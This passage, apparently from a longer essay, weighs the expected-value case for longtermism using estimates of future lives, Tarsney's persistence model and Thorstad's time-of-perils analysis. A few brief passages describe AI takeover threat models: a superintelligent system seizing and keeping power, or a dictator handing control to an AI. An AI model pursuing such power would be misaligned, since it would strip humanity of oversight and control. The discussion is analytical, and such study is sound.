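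Critics also object that the field prefers building dangerous technology safely to not building it. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord's policy recommendations in *The Precipice* favour research on aligned AI over delaying or stopping development. They attribute this to a belief that nobody can halt technological progress. The treaty on weather modification gives some reason to doubt that belief. The criticism fits some longtermists better than others. The forum post *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* notes that longtermists have no agreed view on technological development, and Tallinn's support for speed limits shows that some of the field's money now goes towards restricting AI.

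Concern about AI may even have sped up its development and so brought the danger closer. Greaves and MacAskill list Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two co-founders of OpenAI, among the prominent people who have voiced such concern. It could have had this effect if it helped lead them to start these companies and the companies then competed with each other.

It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Powerful AI is so valuable commercially that other companies might have built it almost as soon, perhaps with less interest in safety. Swoboda and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that concern about safety caused the surge of investment in AI, but this doesn't settle whether a few worried founders made a difference in the early years.

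Research grants can also speed up AI development. UK AISI describes alignment research as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. A system that follows instructions better is a better product, so the same research might make each model safer and bring the next one sooner. Work on monitoring or outside testing probably speeds up development less.

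Funders may also have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to be the second-largest funder in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports.

It can be unclear whether very general measures would raise or lower existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney consider the suggestion that faster economic growth would lower it by getting humanity through a dangerous period more quickly. They reply that growth might also bring powerful AI sooner, before the governments and companies in charge of it have acquired better values. They do not know which effect is larger.

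Suppose that $1 billion of AI work either reduces the risk by 1% or, if it backfires, increases it by 1%. If the chance of backfiring is 40%, the expected reduction is 0.2% of the risk, which is a fifth of Greaves and MacAskill's figure but still about 1,000 times better per dollar than health systems. At 50%, the expected reduction is zero, and above 50% the work does harm in expectation. Because the future is so large, that harm would be on the same scale as the claimed benefit.

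## How much is at stake, and would the benefits last?

On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $100 to reduce the risks from asteroids, pandemics and AI lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by between 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻¹². Comparing these reductions with the 0.025 lives that $100 of bednets saves requires multiplying them by the number of future lives that a catastrophe would prevent. It also requires assuming that humanity, after escaping one catastrophe, would survive long enough for most of those lives to be lived.

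### Counting future lives

The number of future lives is the number of centuries humanity has left, times the average number of people born in each. The data website Our World in Data gives an example. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammalian species, it has about 800,000 years left. With a steady population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 88 years, 12.5 billion people would be born each century, or 100 trillion (10¹⁴) over the whole period. About 100 billion people have lived so far.

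Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reaches the same total for a future confined to the Earth. For the Solar System, he uses a duration of about 2.5 billion years, the average of a minimum of one million and a maximum of five billion, which is how long the Sun has left in its present stage. He assumes energy limits the population. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so he scales ten billion lives per century up to about 2 × 10¹⁹. For the Milky Way, his maximum is ten trillion years, by which time few new stars will be forming. He again takes the average, then halves it because the vacuum of space might collapse.

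Conscious minds that ran on computers would need less energy than biological humans. If each used about 20 watts, as a human brain does, 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power roughly 10¹⁴ of them. Greaves and MacAskill use six of Newberry's scenarios.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
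| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Newberry rounds to powers of ten, but not always consistently. Both Solar System rows should have the same duration, 25 million centuries. The 10²⁵ for the Milky Way also looks like a mistake. He multiplies the Solar System's population by the number of stars, and 10¹⁹ × 10¹¹ is 10³⁰. Neither error matters much here, since Greaves and MacAskill base their calculations on far smaller totals.

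The evidence is best for the first row, which rests on the lifespans of other species and on population forecasts. Even there, a million years is an estimate of how long humanity would last if it faced only natural dangers. Newberry doesn't lower it for human-caused risks, because early extinction could take away at most a million years, while bringing the risks under control could add hundreds of millions.

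Future population is also uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that low birth rates in rich societies will make the world's population shrink indefinitely after about 2100. If there were an average of 100 million lives per century, the figure in the first row would fall to 10¹².

For the other rows, Newberry has no record to extrapolate from. He relies instead on the absence of any known physical barrier to space settlement, and on early steps such as the Voyager probes, which have left the Solar System. He also assumes that a civilisation able to fill the available space would do so.

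### Why the largest scenario dominates

Suppose someone gives the biological Milky Way scenario a probability of 0.01%, the biological Solar System scenario 1%, and the first Earth scenario the rest. The Milky Way then contributes 10³² lives to the expected total, the Solar System 10²⁵ and the Earth about 10¹⁴. The expected total is therefore about 10³², and the Earth scenario adds almost nothing to it, even though this person thinks that scenario almost certain. A 50% chance that humanity dies out soon would only halve the total.

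Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. A one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the Solar System would be enough to produce that number. But they understand why people are reluctant to base everything on small probabilities of speculative futures, so they also use two lower estimates. The first, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System. The second, 10¹⁴, gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

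The Doomsday Argument suggests that even 10¹⁴ is too high. It assumes that each person's place in the order of all human births is random, so each person has a 10% chance of being among the first 10%. If 100 billion people have been born so far, the total has a 10% chance of exceeding a trillion and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 10¹⁴.

Newberry replies that philosophers have not agreed on how to reason about such cases. One rival principle exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument. Under this principle, a person's own existence is evidence that the total number of people is large, because a world with more people had more chances of including that person.

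He also points out that the Doomsday Argument implies an infinite expected number of people, because the probability of reaching a given total is only inversely proportional to that total. This reply is weaker because it requires that the total have no upper limit. If R people have been born so far and the total cannot exceed C, the expected total is R × (1 + ln(C/R)). For a limit of 10⁴⁵, the expected total is about eight trillion, less than a tenth of the Earth-only estimate. Anyone who accepts the Doomsday Argument should therefore use a much lower number than Greaves and MacAskill do.

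### Lives saved per $100

The next table multiplies the risk reductions by the three estimates. The last column shows how many future lives must be at stake for each kind of work to do ten times as much good as bednets.

| Use of $100 | Lives, if 10²⁴ are at stake | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ | Future lives needed for ten times bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
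| Finding the remaining 10 km asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Better health systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 10¹⁵ |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Bednets (near-future benefit) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

With 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ lives at stake, every option beats bednets by a factor of at least 12. With 10¹⁴, spending on health systems does slightly worse than bednets, and the remaining asteroid work does far worse. Spaceguard did twice as well as bednets, which falls short of "many times", and astronomers have already done that work. Only spending on AI meets that standard, at 100 lives per $100, or 4,000 times the figure for bednets.

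The estimates for asteroid detection and health systems are based on better data than those for AI, but they support strong longtermism only if the future holds far more than 10¹⁴ lives. A longtermist who makes the more cautious assumption of 10¹⁴ lives has to rely on AI, where both the 0.1% risk and the 1% reduction per billion dollars are judgements.

With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, a billion dollars must lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40 million to do ten times as much good as it would if spent on bednets. To match bednets, it needs to achieve only a tenth of that, or 2.5 in a billion. Spending on health systems falls just short, at about 2 in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is 1 in 100,000, so their two judgements could together be 4,000 times too optimistic and AI work would still match bednets.

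The last column shows that the size of the future hardly matters for AI. If the estimated risk reduction is right, 2.5 × 10¹¹ future lives are enough, which is 25 centuries at ten billion lives each. Even the eight trillion lives that the Doomsday Argument allows would be more than enough. A critic of the AI case should therefore focus on how much the spending reduces risk. For health systems, the size of the future matters as much as the risk reduction.

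### The next century's share

In the fourth step of the standard argument, Greaves and Tarsney put only about 10⁸ of 10¹⁶ future lives in the next century. Newberry's report supports correcting this step. One of his scenarios also has 10¹⁶ future lives, but it assumes 10¹⁰ lives per century, about 100 times their figure, for a million centuries (based on the interval between mass extinctions).

Even if there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, a century with 10¹⁰ lives contains only 0.01% of them. Greaves and Tarsney also allow the far future to start 1,000 years from now. The ten centuries before then would contain 10¹¹ lives, or 0.001% of 10¹⁶. The step would fail only if the expected number of lives after the next century were no larger than the number within it.

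With 10¹⁶ expected future lives instead of 10¹⁴, spending on health systems would save two lives per $100, 80 times the benchmark, so the argument would no longer depend on the AI estimate. A 1% chance that a trillion people live in each century for 100 million years is enough to give 10¹⁶. That scenario is less exotic than filling the galaxy, but it still goes well beyond present population forecasts.

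### Would the effects wash out?

All these calculations assume that present actions can change the far future in a lasting and foreseeable way. If the washing-out hypothesis is right, present actions can't do this because their expected effects fade too quickly.

There are good reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that experts' political and economic forecasts are often little better than chance, and become less accurate the further ahead they reach. In complex systems, tiny differences at the start can lead to very different results. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted what effects their actions would have even a few centuries later.

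Some lasting effects are easy to achieve. A corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, but this does nobody any good. The longtermist needs an effect that is lasting, foreseeable and important.

Greaves and MacAskill look for such effects in what they call persistent states. A persistent state is a set of conditions the world could be in at a single moment, where the world, once in the set, can be expected to stay in it for an extremely long time. If there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world could soon settle into either, then an action that makes the better one more likely has effects that don't fade quickly. We can conclude this without predicting the details of life in the year 10,000.

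Their main example is extinction, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. The alternative, in which humanity exists, also has to be persistent. The world is already in that state, so its persistence depends on whether humanity can expect to last once it gets through the present dangers, which is less certain than the permanence of extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill's other examples involve AI. A superintelligent system might seize power and keep it. Or a dictator might use such a system to detect every plot and put down every rebellion, then hand power to it before dying. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died or the army changed sides, but software can be copied indefinitely, and an army of machines might never mutiny. The population could be enormous in these futures, so the loss would lie in how badly those lives went, or in what the system did with its power. No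 such regime has existed, so claims about its stability rest on argument, not observation.

Tarsney distinguishes four conditions that a strategy of this kind must meet. The target state must be better than the alternative, people must be able to make it more likely, it must last if they reach it, and the alternative must last if they don't. The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If a campaign abolishes a bad law that would have been repealed ten years later anyway, the campaign makes a difference for only ten years, however long the reform survives.

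### Tarsney's model

Tarsney turns the worry about persistence into a calculation. He imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to spend either on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk. The health programme would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, which gives 10,000 years of healthy life at 30 years per life. Tarsney uses this amount as his unit of value, so the risk-reduction programme is better if it is worth more than 1.

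He starts the far future 1,000 years from now, in 3022, and calls this t = 0. The programme slightly raises the probability that a civilisation exists at that point. This advantage lasts until a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived until 3022. A later catastrophe would nullify the advantage by destroying the civilisation that the programme had saved. So would the arrival of another intelligent species on Earth or settlers from another star, because they would have taken humanity's place if it had gone extinct.

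If nullifying events happen at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The value of the programme, in a future with space settlement, is then

EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n((t − tₗ)s)) × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t_f.

The part in large brackets is the yearly value of having a civilisation, first on Earth and then around other stars. Here n(x) is the number of stars within x light years of Earth.

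| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the probability that a civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | Yearly value on Earth | 600,000 units (six billion healthy people) |
| vₛ | Yearly value per settled star | 30,000 units (300 million healthy people) |
| s | Speed of settlement | One-tenth of the speed of light |
| tₗ | Start of settlement | 0, the year 3022 |
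| t_f | End of the period | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |
| r | Rate of nullifying events | Left open |

To find n(x), Tarsney assumes that settlers spread out in all directions and multiplies the volume of the resulting sphere by the density of stars. Within 130,000 light years, he uses a density of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year, based on the Milky Way's 200 billion stars. Beyond that, he uses the density of the surrounding group of galaxies, which is about 76,000 times lower.

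His value for p is deliberately low. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next 1,000 years, it would raise its chance of surviving by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the working hours in that period. 1% of that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If people never settle space, the part for the stars drops out, and Tarsney ends the period after 500 million years, roughly the earliest time at which the Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable. The formula becomes

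EV = p × vₑ × (1 − e^(−r × t_f))/r.

Unless r, the yearly rate of nullifying events, is extremely small, the programme is worth about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / r times as much as public health. It is therefore worth more than public health only if r is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one nullifying event in 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may exceed that limit by itself. Even with no nullifying events, the programme is worth only six times as much as public health.

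With space settlement, the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so dividing r by ten makes the benefits about 10,000 times larger while people are spreading through the Milky Way. The break-even rate is 0.000135 a year, or one event in about 7,400 years.

| Nullifying events per year | Average wait (years) | Value if people stay on Earth | Value with space settlement |
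|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

### How safe does the future have to be?

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk in the next century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. If that rate continued after 3022, it would be 13 times too high for the programme to beat public health, even with space settlement. On Tarsney's cautious inputs, the argument works only if the future is much safer than Ord thinks the present is. Tarsney accepts that risk may fall as people spread out and learn to control their technologies. He still keeps r constant because new dangers may replace the old ones, just as most of today's greatest dangers were unimaginable a hundred years ago.

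However, the required level of safety depends heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies that $1 million lowers existential risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's value. Putting 10⁻⁸ into the Earth-only formula raises the break-even rate to 0.6% a year, or one event in about 170 years. This is slightly too generous, because preventing a catastrophe this century counts in Tarsney's model only if humanity also survives the next nine centuries. At Ord's rate of risk, humanity has about a 19% chance of doing so, which lowers the break-even rate to roughly 0.12% a year, or one event in about 860 years. A civilisation that never leaves the Earth could plausibly be that safe.

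Tarsney's result for an Earth-only future is more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill's mostly because they differ on what money can achieve now. At r = 10⁻⁶, the expected future in Tarsney's model is about a million years long, as in the estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. With his value of p, the programme does about 80 times less good than public health, and with theirs it does thousands of times more. Including replacement civilisations would make little difference to this comparison. Tarsney thinks they appear at a rate of at most one per million years, so they would at most double r and halve the benefits.

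Tarsney responds to the pessimistic result by arguing that nobody should rely on a single value of r. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 10⁻⁶ or lower. The probability of both is one in a million. The programme is worth at least 47 million in that case, so its expected value is at least 47, even if it achieves nothing in every other case. As with the number of future lives, the most favourable scenario accounts for most of the average.

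Tarsney thinks these probabilities are conservative, since space settlement seems to need only feasible technology and understandable motives. He also considers more extreme possibilities, including settlement at 80% of the speed of light and stars surrounded by computers that run vast numbers of simulated minds. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the probability of such things might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them irrelevant to the calculation. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

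The figure of 47 depends on a very small probability. The chance that $1 million prevents a catastrophe and that the favourable scenario is also true is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ times one in a million, or 2 in 10²⁰. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for someone willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities, but that it may otherwise depend on more optimistic empirical claims. With a larger p, much less of the value depends on such small probabilities.

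His results also affect which longtermist projects look best. At r = 10⁻⁵, 99% of the benefits arrive within about a million years, so it may make sense to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than trillions. Efforts to improve institutions or values probably have a higher r than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or would have made it anyway. If people settle space and r is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, making r ten times higher makes a project thousands of times less valuable, all else equal.

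## Does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

The standard argument combines a high risk of catastrophe now with an enormous expected future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the two are in tension. If the risk is high in every century, humanity will probably not last long, so preventing one catastrophe saves far fewer lives than the future could hold. He accepts expected value and total welfare for the sake of argument, so a longtermist can't answer him by appealing to either.

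### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model devised by Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction in each century is a constant r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

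Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which add up to v/r. The value of the action is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

A higher risk doesn't make it more valuable to cut this century's risk by a given fraction. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future that follows can also be expected to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one extra century.

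If the action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. A reduction of d is worth dv/r, so going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is a reduction of this second kind, by 10⁻¹² in probability per $100 spent. The table shows how the value of that reduction changes with the level of constant risk, assuming ten billion lives per century.

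| Risk per century | Expected centuries after this one | Far-future lives at stake | Far-future lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 99 | 10¹² | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10¹³ | 10 | 400 times |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times |

If the risk is 20% per century, work on AI is only slightly better than bednets, so the benefit ratio claim fails. For the work to do ten times as much good as bednets, humanity's expected future must be about 25 centuries long, which requires a constant risk below about 3.8% per century. The last row matches the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, so anyone who uses that estimate is in effect assuming that the average risk in later centuries will be no higher than Ord's figure for natural risks alone.

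The first row understates the value of the work because it combines a pessimistic total risk with Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1% for AI. Someone who puts the total at 20% may well think that half of it comes from AI, which is a 10% risk. If $1 billion still removes 1% of the AI risk, the reduction per $100 is 100 times larger, and the work saves 4 far-future lives per $100, 160 times as many as bednets.

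Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, and the simple model does rule that out. But strong longtermism only requires far-future benefits to be many times greater than near-future ones. Whether they are depends again on how much of the risk a billion dollars removes.

### Growth and lasting reductions

Thorstad considers two possibilities that the simple model leaves out and that could favour the longtermist. Later centuries may be worth more than this one, and an action may also lower later risks. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the value of a century stays constant, or if it grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to that number's square or cube.

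| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes reducing the risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. With cubic growth, the same 10% cut is about 1,200 times more valuable at a risk of 2% than at 20%, because a civilisation facing the lower risk is likely to survive longer and reach the largest gains.

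Growth would be roughly cubic if settlers spread through space in all directions, as in Tarsney's model. Thorstad points out that they would have to start soon, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. He also considers exponential growth, which could make the expected value infinite, but finds it implausible over long periods. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

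Lowering later risks helps less than one might expect. In the simple model, abolishing all risk for N centuries is worth only Nv, and cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. It is hard to think of anything people could do now that would achieve a permanent 90% cut.

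### A time of perils

Few people who estimate a high risk for this century expect it to stay that high for ever. Many, including Ord, accept some version of the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea, arguing that a civilisation that acquires the power to destroy itself either learns to control that power or dies out.

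To model this, suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a lower level q. A world that has come through the dangerous period has an expected value of S = v(1 − q)/q. If humanity survives this century, it gains the following:

- this century and the expected value of the remaining dangerous ones, which together are worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r
- a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of getting through the rest of the dangerous period and reaching the safe world, which is worth S.

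An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. Multiplying the two gains by fr gives its value:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)S.

The first part can never be more than v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. For example, if the risk is 20%, the cut is 10%, the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the safe world is worth 9,999v. The first part of the formula is then 0.1 × 0.36v, or 0.036v, and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v.

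The middle columns below show the value of the same 10% cut for other dangerous periods and later risks. The last column shows how many far-future lives $100 of AI work would save, based on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and a later risk of 0.01%.

| Dangerous period (centuries) | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% | AI work, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v | 80 |
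| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v | 41 |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v | 13 |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.04 |

(Thorstad's text gives 0.1% as the later risk for the 160v case, but his formula and table give 0.01%.)

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so safety afterwards hardly matters. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

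Thorstad concludes that reducing risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Longtermism needs only a weaker claim, whose conditions are easier to meet. With a later risk of 0.01%, AI work does at least ten times as much good as bednets if the dangerous period lasts no more than 28 centuries.

A higher risk can also make a proportional cut more valuable if the time of perils is short. The second part of the formula contains r(1 − r)^(N−1), which increases with r until r reaches 1/N. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, a 10% cut is about eight times more valuable at a risk of 20% than at 2%. If it lasts 20 centuries, any increase in risk above 5% makes the cut less valuable. So Thorstad's point that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk doesn't hold for proportional cuts in a short time of perils.

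### Why would the risk fall?

Reducing the risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Later technologies will presumably be more powerful, so the same reasoning might suggest that the risk will rise. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect it to fall instead.

**Wisdom.** Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does, acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity would become wiser soon or how much that would lower the risk. For example, if greater unity led a country with 5% of the world's people to act for everyone, it would be concerned with only 20 times as many people, far short of a factor of 2,000. Patience has limits too, because voters may reject a government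 much more patient than they are.

The comparison between 20 and 2,000 is loose, since caring 20 times as much about a risk might reduce it by more or less than a factor of 20. Thorstad concedes that several virtues together might achieve what none could alone, but he is right that nobody has worked out how.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled economic growth in a society that divides its workers between producing consumer goods, C, and safety, H. Existential risk in the model is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where ε and β measure how strongly the risk responds to each. If both are 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety halves it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so a rational society moves workers into safety. Under some conditions, the risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero.

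Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts three of its assumptions. First, consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, but the dangers that worry pessimists most, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. Second, work on safety can also create new dangers. A system that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. Third, Aschenbrenner assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others, and pessimists complain that governments spend far too little.

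**Space settlement.** Once people live on many planets, no single asteroid or volcano can kill everyone. But Ord puts the natural risk at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI system that could take over the Earth, or from a pathogen spread by someone who could infect everyone on Earth. Settlements many light years apart would have time to prepare for a danger spreading from elsewhere, but building them would take many millennia.

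This is convincing for AI but less so for pandemics. People on Mars would live in sealed habitats, and visitors would travel for months, so symptoms of a fast-acting disease would appear before they arrived. A pathogen designed to stay undetected for years could still reach the settlement.

**AI.** A friendly superintelligent system might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. Leaving it out is a significant gap because the standard argument relies heavily on AI.

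The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes state risks, which persist for as long as the world is in a certain condition, from transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one condition to another. Nuclear war is a state risk, because the chance of one accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk. If humanity survives it, the danger might not recur, and a model that repeats the risk every century would then overstate the total. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build, in which case it poses no danger.

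The post accepts that some risk would remain unless a friendly system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. This condition is demanding because the system would have to keep both its power and its good intentions for thousands of centuries. If people had misjudged its intentions, the result might be a permanent tyranny. The rapid progress of AI in 2025 and 2026 makes an early transition more likely, which would support the view that the dangerous period will be short, but it is little evidence of how safe the world would be afterwards.

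### How likely does a time of perils have to be?

None of these reasons is conclusive, but a longtermist doesn't have to be sure that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. The expected number of centuries after this one is 0.05 × 8,000 + 0.95 × 4, or about 404. AI work then saves about 4 far-future lives per $100, which is 160 times as many lives as bednets save for the same money. It would still save ten times as many as bednets if the probability of the time of perils were only about 0.26%, or 1 in 380.

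*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. Even 0.5% would be enough here. Thorstad could answer that the hypothesis is very specific, since the risk has to fall soon, fall a long way and never rise again for long. That is a reason for a low probability, but pushing it below 0.26% would take stronger evidence than his objections, which mostly show that the arguments for a fall are incomplete.

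Uncertainty about the level of risk also affects the estimated chance of long-term survival. The post discusses the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.4%, which is too low because the lower rate determines most of the average chance of survival over long periods.

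This doesn't always help the longtermist, however. Suppose the risk is constant, and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at any constant risk, so it is worth 0.1v here. Multiplying the average reduction in risk (one percentage point) by the average value of surviving the century (about 500v) gives 5v, which is too high because it combines the large reduction from the dangerous world with the long future from the safe one. Uncertainty raises the value of a proportional cut only if the risk may be high now *and* low later.

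The post also objects that most existential risks are not risks of extinction. Humans might survive for a very long time after a nuclear war destroyed civilisation, and today's greenhouse gas emissions would affect them. Other species would probably outlive humanity too. These are reasons to care about the far future even if civilisation is likely to collapse. But they don't restore the large value of preventing the collapse, which depends on what civilisation would otherwise achieve.

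### Other patterns of risk and growth

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends the model to use years instead of centuries and to let the effects of an action last for any length of time. In one example, the risk of extinction is 20% over the next 100 years and then 0.01% a year, and the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

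He then compares 20 combinations of risk and growth. "Two great filters" means that there are two dangerous periods, each followed by a safer one. Under logistic growth, value rises rapidly and then levels off at a high ceiling. The table gives the value of removing 0.01% of the risk for five years, measured in years of the present world.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
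|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest figure is about 100 million times the smallest. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the value can stay high even if the time of perils isn't humanity's last. The logistic column shows that the value could also be high without a fall in risk. If the world soon became vastly more valuable, for example through AI, even a few centuries of it could be worth a great deal. Thorstad doesn't consider this kind of growth.

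Even the smallest figure, 0.0005 of a year of the present world, amounts to about 3.4 million years of healthy life, since a full year contains about 6.8 billion. At 30 healthy years per life, that is about 113,000 lives, which would cost roughly $450 million to save with bednets. Nobody knows what it would cost to remove 0.01% of the total risk for five years, but if it costs less than $45 million, it does more than ten times as much good per dollar as bednets. About a fifth of that good falls within the next century.

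Longer-lasting effects are worth more, but with diminishing returns. With constant risk and value, an effect that lasts 500 years is worth about 60 times as much as one that lasts five, but one that lasts 2,000 years is worth only about 50% more than one that lasts 500. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else might have done the same thing a little later. He warns readers not to put much confidence in any single estimate. This is sensible because there is so little evidence for choosing between the rows and columns.

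### Mistakes in published figures

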